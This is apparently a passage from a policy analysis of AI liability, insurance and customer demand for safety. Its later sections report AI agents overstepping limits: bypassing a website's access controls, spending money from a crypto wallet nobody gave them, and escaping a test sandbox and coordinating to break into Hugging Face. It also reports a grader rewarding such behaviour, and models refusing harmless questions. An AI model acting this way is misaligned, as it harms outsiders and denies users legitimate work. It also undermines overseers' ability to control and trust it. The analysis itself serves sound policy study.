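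This could influence even a skeptical developer, which only has to believe that minor accidents happen and that courts would punish them. Weil and Arnold see it as an advantage of ordinary liability that people who disagree about a risk can still accept the rule, because companies pay only if the harm occurs. But ordinary liability, like Friedman's scheme, has little influence on a skeptic, which doesn't expect the harm to occur.

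This is difficult because a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability that the experts dispute. American constitutional law is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. At nine times the harm, the award in this example would be $450 million, and the expected penalty would be $45 million instead of $1 billion.

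Weil also wants courts to treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, though Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the worst losses. Weil and Arnold stress that compulsory insurance doesn't replace liability. If courts rarely make developers pay, insurers have little to cover and little reason to charge a reckless developer more.

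### Own care or a common floor

Under present law, a company reduces its liability mostly through its own care. If OpenAI prevents a suicide, it avoids a lawsuit whether or not xAI tests its chatbots. Liability therefore helps keep a skeptical developer in a safety agreement, because the developer still benefits from its own precautions when a rival cheats. But it gives the developer little reason to care what its rivals do.

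In negligence cases, courts consider what other companies do when they decide what counts as reasonable care. Once most developers run a certain test, a plaintiff can cite that practice against a developer that doesn't, so staying outside a shared floor makes a company easier to sue. The same reasoning can work against safety, because if no developer runs the test, each can defend itself by pointing to the others. Courts limit that defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt precautions.

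European law could have a similar effect. A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defense. When one company publishes a new way to find dangerous behavior, the defense gets weaker for every developer.

A floor would also make lawsuits more dangerous for a company that cheats. If a company publicly promised to run certain tests and a plaintiff's lawyers later find that it didn't, it can be questioned about deception as well as carelessness. But this works only after someone has been hurt and has sued, which may be years after the cheating began.

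If lawsuits have already forced a developer to spend more on safety, it has another reason to want a common minimum. In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI asked for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company." If safeguards for teenagers cost OpenAI $300 million a year, it would like its competitors to have the same expense. This reason depends on legal exposure, so a developer with few consumer customers and no lawsuits would gain little from a floor on teenage safety. Its spending would mostly help a rival that already has those costs.

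## Whether insurers reward safety

A developer can buy insurance that covers most of the cost of being sued. That weakens the incentive liability gives it to prevent accidents, because preventing one then mostly saves the insurer's money. An insured developer has a financial reason to be careful mainly if care makes its insurance cheaper or easier to get.

### How an insurer could enforce a floor

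Suppose a developer wants $200 million of cover against claims. The insurer expects a developer that keeps the safety floor to have a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that uses up all the cover, and a developer that doesn't to have a 4 percent chance. Expected claims are then $4 million a year with the floor and $8 million without it. If the insurer adds 50 percent for its costs and profit, the premiums are $6 million and $12 million, so keeping the floor saves the developer $6 million a year.

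The insurer then sets conditions, such as certain tests before each release and prompt reports of any incident. It can send auditors to check, or hire people to attack the model. If the developer breaks the terms, the insurer can reject a claim or decline to renew the policy.

Refusing cover probably puts more pressure on developers than raising the price. In the earlier repeated game, the floor cost each developer $1 billion a year, and a $6 million discount would pay for less than 1% of that. But many businesses won't buy from an uninsured supplier. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes how smaller AI vendors need insurance to win corporate contracts and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. The largest developers are harder to pressure this way because they can offer to cover customers' losses themselves. Microsoft promised in 2023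 to do this for copyright claims against its customers, who believed it could pay.

An insurer that covered every leading developer could also help them detect cheating. If it told the others whenever it canceled a policy over a failed audit, they might learn of a breach within months. Quicker detection makes cheating much less attractive, so these notices could strengthen the agreement more than any discount on premiums.

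### When insurance makes companies careless

Insurance can also create moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $100 million, and a $3 million precaution would cut the chance to 1 percent. Without insurance, the precaution saves an expected $4 million, so the developer takes it. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, the precaution saves the developer nothing, so the developer stops taking it. Making the developer pay the first $25 million of any loss isn't enough, because the precaution then saves it only $1 million. The insurer has to verify the precaution and lower the premium to reflect it.

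Even an insurer that does this perfectly only restores the incentive the developer had before it bought insurance. Trout therefore argues that insurance can reduce harm overall only where companies were already taking too little care and the insurer has better incentives than they do. A company might take too little care, for example, because it could not pay the damages it would owe, or because its managers ignore rare events.

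Skepticism can have the same effect. Suppose the developer thinks the chance of the accident is only 1 percent, and that the precaution would cut it to 0.2 percent. By its own estimate the precaution saves $800,000, so it won't spend $3 million on it. The insurer still believes the original figures and, leaving aside its costs and profit, charges $5 million without the precaution and $1 million with it. The developer now spends $3 million to save $4 million in premiums, even though it still believes its own estimate of the risk.

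This works only if the developer buys the insurance. The precaution and the cheaper premium together cost it $4 million a year and protect it from a loss it values at $1 million. It would rather go uninsured, unless the law requires insurance or being insured brings in more than $3 million a year from customers.

Trout finds that insurers put more effort into monitoring their customers when they cover a few large policies than when they cover many small ones, and that specialists and customer-owned insurers do best. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for large spills and leaks from storage tanks seems to have made them more careful.

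An insurer can also cut its losses by helping customers avoid blame. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes cases in which lawyers supplied by cyber insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked companies, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the companies harder to sue, but they learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

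Courts judge negligence partly by industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry wants every customer to meet the usual standard. It has less reason to pay for research that would raise that standard, because customers that didn't meet the new one would be easier to sue. Such an insurer might enforce an existing safety floor well but resist a higher one.

### Small accidents and large ones

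Trout now works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). He did this research before he joined, and AIUC didn't fund it, but his conclusions favor a larger role for insurers.

He sees little need to intervene over small product accidents. Customers and competitors already push developers to prevent them, and ordinary business insurance probably covers most of the resulting claims, including those over invented facts and copyright. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance didn't fully cover, was too large to fit this pattern.

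Large disasters are mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer will pay for a single error, so fifty lawsuits over one fault in a model would share one limit. Trout doubts that a company in any industry could get more than $20 billion of commercial cover, even by combining several policies. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, so an AI accident twice as bad would use up that $20 billion.

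That ceiling also limits what insurers can do about judgment-proof companies. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay a $20 billion judgment without insurance. The damages it couldn't pay far exceed what any insurer would cover.

Developers' actual cover is much smaller than $20 billion. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a press report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks. That is less than a fifth of the hypothetical $1.65 billion cost of its coordinated chatbot lawsuits. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged the cover, says insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

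Anthropic similarly warns investors in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A prospectus lists a wide range of things that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it is consistent with what brokers report.

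Trout nevertheless thinks insurers could do the most good with large disasters, because customers and competitors do so little to prevent them. An insurer with billions at stake can't wait for claims to show where the danger lies, so it has to study how a disaster could happen and insist on safeguards. His best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right, while the estimate in a government report was one per 20,000 years.

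It is unclear how well this would carry over to AI. Reactors run for decades, while developers replace their models within months, and Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to keep up. Their job would be easier in one respect, though, because they can test a live model quite cheaply but can't melt down a power plant to study the effects.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

The most discouraging precedent is cyber insurance. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in October 2012 to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims data to learn which defenses worked, require those defenses, and charge less to companies that had them.

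The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security. Insurers usually sent customers long questionnaires rather than inspecting their computers. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then based the premium on the company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security usually paid the same as before.

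Insurers also had poor data. Many victims never reported attacks, and hackers changed their methods, so one year's claims did little to predict the next year's. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who raised prices steeply. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult for insurers. Companies have strong reasons to hide AI failures, and experts don't agree on how to make a model safe. So many businesses rely on the same few models that one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require testing and incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to do so.

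Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain defenses, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

Both accounts can be right, because cyber insurers mostly failed to reward good security with lower prices but had some success in requiring a few basic defenses. A shared safety floor depends more on requirements than on prices, since it sets a minimum. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but it is much harder to check whether a developer has tested properly for dangerous abilities. Insurers would probably be better at enforcing the rule that two employees must approve any copy of a model's weights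 than at enforcing a 25 percent share of compute.

Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. If premiums rise with a developer's size and number of users, the whole industry has a reason to expand more cautiously. That may be true, but it doesn't help a safety floor, because a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would pay the same.

### Insurers are pulling back

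For now, many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI altogether. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal" rather than by telling customers which safeguards would qualify them for cover. It thinks the main cause is that insurers can't see how their customers use AI or confirm that they have the safeguards they claim. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organizations to check this. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS paper.

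More than 60 insurers, including AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American, have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. According to a press report that CSIS cites, regulators had approved over 80 percent of these requests by April 2026. Berkley's especially broad wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because someone wrongly accused it of using AI. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

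Much of the wording comes from Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard forms for American insurers. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that Verisk introduced in January 2026. The first removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage under product liability cover. If a retailer's chatbot accused another store of selling counterfeit boots and that store sued, either of the first two exclusions could leave the retailer to pay.

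The forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what that phrase covers. Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use the forms, and a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed thinks this will become clear only as companies renew their policies.

Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting more exclusions, this time for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Policies written for human mistakes may not cover a third-party accident like this one. Some define a "user" as an employee or contractor, and CSIS notes that they might not cover what an agent does on its own.

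An exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies, so it doesn't reward safety. It doesn't create moral hazard either, since a developer without cover pays for its own accidents. Exclusions may have a greater effect on safety through developers' customers. Developers' standard contracts usually limit what they owe a customer to twelve months of fees, except for copyright and similar claims. A bank that has lost its own AI cover therefore bears most of the loss when a model fails, which gives it more reason to choose a reliable model or use AI less.

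Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unfounded. They point out that many existing policies already cover AI claims without mentioning AI. They expect dedicated AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about the growth, but if Schwarcz and Wolff are right about cyber insurance, a large market could still do little for safety.

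### Cover that depends on safety

A few specialist insurers tie cover to safety. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover to companies certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla, which covers failures such as invented facts, offers up to $25 million.

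These policies are useful to a company that sells a customer-service agent, but their coverage is tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic's copyright settlement was thirty times AIUC's maximum coverage. The policies also focus on how well a product works, so they would mostly enforce the part of a safety floor that customers already pay for.

There appears to be no public case in which a leading developer's premium or cover changed because of its safety practices. The closest example is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and became an AIUC policyholder in February 2026. AIUC requires certification, so the company's cover depended on meeting a safety standard. But ElevenLabs may have met most of the standard already, so this doesn't show that it made its product safer to qualify. Sellers reports that Anthropic is paying more to insure its directors and officers against lawsuits. Companies commonly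 pay more for this when they are about to sell shares to the public, so the increase is weak evidence about safety.

Insurance contracts are usually private, so a developer may have negotiated a discount without announcing it. But a discount can't encourage other developers to earn one if they don't know about it.

### Which remedies a skeptic would accept

Three proposals are meant to make insurers reward developers for guarding against large disasters: compulsory insurance, catastrophe bonds, and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. To compare them, suppose each of five developers considers buying $300 million of cover. A worried developer thinks it has a 2 percent chance each year of a disaster that would use up the cover, so it expects to collect $6 million a year on average. A skeptical developer puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and expects to collect $30,000.

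| Source of cover | Yearly cost of $300 million of cover | What might persuade a skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurer | $18 million to $30 million | A law, or customers who insist on it |
| Catastrophe bond | $30 million to $42 million | A law |
| Mutual | $8 million in a year without claims | The threat of something more expensive |

The first row uses Trout's estimate, based on talks with insurers, that they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. At the prices Trout estimates, even the worried developer would need another reason to buy, such as fear of bankruptcy.

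Trout would therefore make cover compulsory, but he thinks the law would mostly duplicate companies' existing policies if it applied to many companies, required only about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude disasters. He would instead require a few leading developers to carry $2 billion or more each against named catastrophes, and bar them from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives. A skeptical developer's captive would probably share its parent's view of the risk, so it would be a poor check on the parent.

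A skeptic would oppose such a law but would still do any safety work that cost less than the insurance discount it earned. On $2 billion of cover, each percentage point off the premium rate would save $20 million a year. The obstacle is getting that much cover, since Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse much more than $500 million per developer.

AI Frontiers proposes raising the money from investors instead. A developer would set up a separate company to sell catastrophe bonds and hold the proceeds. Each year the developer would pay investors 10 to 14 percent of that money. If a defined disaster happened, investors would lose some or all of the money, which would go toward the damage. An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and safer developers would pay less. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover between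 them, so the $300 million per developer in the table would need a much larger market.

The bonds would also need a clear definition of the disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not match the actual harm. The bonds could also pay once losses across the industry passed a threshold, but then one developer's carelessness could trigger payment on everyone's bonds.

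A skeptical developer wouldn't issue these bonds voluntarily and might prefer to buy them, since they pay well for bearing a risk it considers tiny. AI Frontiers suggests that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would be a sign that the danger is greater than developers assume. Investors could also be avoiding the bonds because they would fail just as technology shares collapsed, a problem AI Frontiers raises.

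A mutual would be easier for a skeptic to accept, because it returns money it doesn't need to its members. Under the table's assumptions, each developer pays in $24 million a year and gets back $16 million if there are no claims. A skeptic expects almost no claims, so it expects to pay about $8 million a year after the refund, which is still far more than the cover is worth to it. But it would prefer the mutual if the government threatened to require cover costing $18 million or more. This is roughly Trout's plan. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to make insurers cover them jointly at a higher price if they didn't.

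Like Friedman's shared liability, a mutual would give developers reason to check each other's safety work. But careful developers might be reluctant to join, because the least careful member would gain the most from sharing the cost of claims. The mutual would need strict entry conditions, though the law limits how it could exclude developers. Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from claims that they organized a boycott, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily keep a rival out. A published test that every member had to pass would probably be easier to defend than a vote by competitors on whom to admit.

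CSIS prefers a layered plan, modeled on a 1957 law for nuclear accidents, in which companies pay for part of the damage only after a disaster. In one version, from a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurance firms, and researchers including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million. An industry-financed fund in the low tens of billions would pay next, with the government as a backstop. If five developers each promised to pay $4 billion into that fund after a disaster, one that put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would expect its promise to cost an average of $400,000 a year.

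The skeptic might sign that promise voluntarily because it expects never to pay, but for the same reason the promise would give it little incentive to spend money on safety. A yearly premium that the skeptic could reduce by keeping the floor would influence it much more, but it would probably agree to one only if a law or its customers required it.

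## Whether safer and more reliable models win business customers

A business buys a model to get work done and will pay extra for safety only if it expects to benefit. Suppose an accounting firm asks an AI agent to merge duplicate invoices, and the agent also deletes several that only look alike. Researchers would call this misalignment because nobody authorized those deletions, while the firm would call it a defective product. Training agents to stay within their instructions solves both problems, so even a skeptical developer has a reason to fund it. Other safety work does much less for customers, so how far they can support a safety floor depends on how much of the work prevents failures like this one.

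### Where safety and quality overlap

The best-known overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to each request. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

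The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should come only from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Because the method takes so little computing power and users prefer the results, developers don't need an agreement with rivals to adopt it.

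In the same experiments, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the researchers asked for respectful ones, but it was more toxic when they asked for toxic ones, because it was better at following instructions. Following instructions well prevents product accidents, but it also makes a model more useful to a customer who wants to harm someone else.

Richard Ren and colleagues studied the overlap more broadly in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined models' results on many ordinary tests into one score for general ability, then checked how closely various safety tests tracked that score. Many tracked it closely. For example, more capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They scored as less safe on a test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, because they knew more.

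The effect of a safety floor depends on which kind of test it uses. If the floor requires a minimum score on a test that tracks general ability, developers will meet it just by releasing their next model. A skeptic can sign that floor without extra spending, but it changes nothing. A floor could do more good if it covered tests where results get worse as models improve, since competition won't fix those, but the skeptic would then have to pay for work its customers don't want. The models in the study are old now. The correlation makes a rising score weak evidence of any special effort on safety, though it doesn't mean that work on truthfulness was wasted.

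### Work that customers may or may not value

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service for businesses that build on its models. A monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions on something important, such as deleting files or sending sensitive data. The monitor can stop the conversation, but OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

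Customers' interest in a monitor depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a month. Twenty go badly wrong and would cost $5,000 each, but the monitor stops half of them, which saves $50,000. If it also interrupts 1 percent of tasks for no good reason, and each interruption takes $20 of an employee's time, the false alarms cost $20,000 and the company is still $30,000 ahead. If it interrupts 3 percent, they cost $60,000, which is more than the monitor saves, and the company would rather switch it off. A developer worried about catastrophe might still want the more sensitive monitor.

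Research on users' complaints is useful to both sides. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to study how people respond to its products and find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Each failure it finds this way is also a product fault it can fix. But users complain mostly about things they notice and dislike, so they are less likely to object when an agent gets them what they asked for by taking a shortcut that harms someone else.

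Interpretability research might eventually help a bank understand why a model rejected a loan application, but a skeptical developer with impatient investors would probably leave that long-term work to others.

Among kinds of safety work, tests for dangerous abilities and research on controlling future systems offer today's customers the least. The tests can even disadvantage them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic tells investors it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations show a need for more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships.

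### What unreliability costs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the paper used the results to estimate how often the model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row.

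The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 percent of questions right on a single try and 92.4 percent of groups right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2 percent of questions right on a single try but only 63.0 percent of groups right every time. These error rates don't carry over to office work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The researchers also work at Google, which makes some of the models they tested.

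For a business, the main cost of inconsistency may be the checking it requires. Suppose an insurer uses a model to read claim forms. An error that nobody catches costs $200, and having an employee check a form costs $3. Checking every form saves money if the model gets more than 1.5 percent of them wrong.

| Share of forms the model gets wrong | Cheapest response | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Check every form | $30,000 |
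| 2% | Check every form | $30,000 |
| 1% | Accept the errors | $20,000 |
| 0.1% | Accept the errors | $2,000 |

The insurer has little reason to pay more for a model that errs on 2 percent of forms than for one that errs on 4 percent, because it has to check every form either way. But it would pay up to $18,000 a month to cut the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Customers may therefore pay little for early improvements in reliability and a great deal for later ones, so a developer that stops halfway would earn almost nothing from its work.

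It also matters whether the errors are predictable. In the exam, roughly half of the models' shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. An insurer can have an employee handle the forms that a model always gets wrong. It can't do that with occasional errors, because it doesn't know which forms they will affect.

Much of this has little to do with safety work. About 73 percent of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects. Developers can also make a model more consistent by using more computing power. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 63.1 percent of groups right every time when it reasoned briefly and 80.5 percent when it reasoned at length. A skeptical developer whose customers demand reliability might reasonably spend the money on better vision and longer reasoning and leave its safety research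 unchanged.

Safeguards can also make a model less reliable for customers. Anthropic's models were the only ones to refuse any of the questions, all of which were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, as a customer with a deadline probably would. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 percent of tries and scored 63.0 percent, but it would have scored 67.4 percent if those refusals had counted as correct.

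When Anthropic's models got a question wrong, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative answer 39 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Google's models and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A careful buyer might like this, because an employee is more likely to check an answer that sounds unsure. But the researchers didn't record how often the models hedged when they were right, so an unsure answer may not have been much more likely to be wrong.

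### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

OpenAI has published cases in which its agents went beyond their instructions. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first ones released under a new disclosure framework in September. By mid-October the list had 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of them happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

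In one case, an agent doing research got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of its responses correct, which could have reinforced this behavior. In another case, on June 26, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to finish a task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned." OpenAI found out in September.

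A business customer would be alarmed if an agent did either of these things on its behalf. But both happened during OpenAI's own testing and training, and the agents took data or money from outsiders. The victims of the best-known case, the July break-in at Hugging Face, were also outsiders.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could hack. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way out, left messages for one another, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. The test was itself safety work, meant to find out which safeguards the models would need.

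OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its customers' data or its products. But the company paused some training of its next models, moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, all at "significant cost and delays to frontier research." Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, reported that training of OpenAI's Astra model stopped for two weeks. In the earlier racing example, a month's lead was worth $500 million if the prize was about $41 billion. At that rate, two weeks would be worth roughly $250 million.

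A skeptical developer could pay for better monitoring to avoid that delay, even if it didn't worry about catastrophe. OpenAI already had a monitoring system but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, how much OpenAI lost depended partly on how seriously it took the danger. It called the incident a "warning shot" and stopped to look for deeper faults in its training. A skeptic might have fixed the immediate problem and restarted within days, so it would have lost less and had less reason to prevent the accident.

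OpenAI's customers already had better protection than Hugging Face did. In a test OpenAI designed afterward, the instructions and controls around its models in ChatGPT could make them more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to run the July tests with fewer safeguards, which was to see what the models could do. Still, it had the protection in place where a failure would have cost it sales but not where a failure would mostly hurt outsiders, which is what we would expect if customers were the main source of pressure.

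### What customers did next

By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The July incident also led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC and several state attorneys general. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists these inquiries and argues that talk of rogue agents distracts from the company's decisions. OpenAI may owe damages, and the bad publicity could also have driven customers away.

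Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks how many of its US business customers pay each AI developer. The figures below come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) for June, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* for July, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) for August, and from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) for October. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in.

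| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

If customers punished OpenAI, the effect was too small to see in these figures. OpenAI's share rose by 0.9 percentage points between July and October, while Anthropic's rose by 1.3. In October, business spending on OpenAI's tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) grew by 2.1 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for Anthropic's.

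This doesn't prove that customers were indifferent. OpenAI also cut its prices and released new models during these months, and it might have grown faster without the break-in. But a skeptical executive would have trouble arguing from these numbers that the break-in lost the company many sales.

### Whether Anthropic's reputation sells its models

Anthropic is the best example on the other side. Kahn reports that its focus on safety has helped it win business from large companies. The timing seems to support this. Between January and July 2026, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points and overtook OpenAI's, according to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026).

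In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, describes misbehaving agents as an operational risk that grows as businesses give them more access to real systems. This is a plausible reason for business customers to care about safety. A hospital that lets an agent handle patients' records, for example, has more at stake than one that uses a chatbot to draft emails. Rolfes also thinks failures could damage companies' trust in Anthropic, and that this matters especially because safety is central to its brand.

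Still, market share is a poor measure of what buyers think about safety. Anthropic sells popular coding tools, and in October engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The company also got a lot of publicity from its dispute with the Pentagon. A bank that chose Claude because its programmers liked it looks the same in Ramp's data as one that chose Claude because it trusted Anthropic's testing.

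Businesses also don't have to choose between AI developers. Ramp found that 52 percent of those using either OpenAI or Anthropic use both, and that switching costs little. Ramp also counts a business that pays a few dollars a month the same as one that pays millions, and its customers include unusually many technology companies.

The reliability results make the connection look even weaker. Anthropic had the largest share of businesses in October, but its best model in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.2, got only 73.7 percent of groups right every time, well below the best models from OpenAI and Google. Businesses may care about a different kind of reliability, such as how well an agent writes code over several hours, or they may be choosing for other reasons.

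Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, explains the changes in share without mentioning safety. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he attributed OpenAI's summer gains to its appeal to developers, and the weak demand for Anthropic's Fable model to its cost and strict data storage requirements. Anthropic had drawn criticism for telling users it would keep their data for 30 days. Such records can help a developer investigate misuse, but a customer with confidential files may see them as a risk.

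Demand for Fable 5 is also a useful test of how much businesses will pay for quality. Ramp considered the model the best on the market when it came out, but it cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month after its release, it accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. If buyers hesitate to pay double for a better model, they will probably hesitate to pay much for safety work that makes no visible difference to their own results.

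Buyers who do want a safer model have little evidence to help them choose. Almost all leading developers publish results on tests of ability, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that they seldom publish results on tests of responsible AI. Buyers who can't compare the models have to rely on each company's reputation. That makes a good reputation valuable, but it also means a company could keep one for some time after its safety work got worse.

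A better test would vary only safety. For example, a developer could offer the same model with and without an extra layer of monitoring, charge more for the monitored version, and see how many customers chose it. Even then, the developer would learn only what customers will pay to protect themselves.

### Cheap models from outside

Ramp counts trust among the advantages that could help OpenAI and Anthropic keep their customers. It tracks the use of Chinese models together with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI offer capable models at low prices, so American companies' use of them might suggest that buyers care more about price than about safety or reliability. Ramp describes a common assumption that businesses turn to such models mainly to cut costs.

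Ramp's data suggest that the trend is real but small. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share using platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 5.8 percent in June and 6.4 percent in August. In June, 96.4 percent of these platforms' customers also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so few had abandoned American developers. They weren't saving money overall either, since the median customer spent $248 per employee that month, about 23 times as much as the median business that spent anything on AI.

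The number is only a rough guide. It's too high in one respect, because the same platforms also sell closed models. It may be too low in others, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to pay such a platform, and one that buys a coding tool may not know which model the tool uses.

A business that uses both cheap and expensive models may be choosing between them by how serious a mistake would be, for example by using the cheap model for product descriptions and the expensive one for contracts. If so, cheap models could spread even while businesses are willing to pay for reliability. This is a guess, because Ramp's figures don't show which tasks go to which model. Some businesses may also prefer an open-weight model because it is safer for their data, which never has to leave their own computers.

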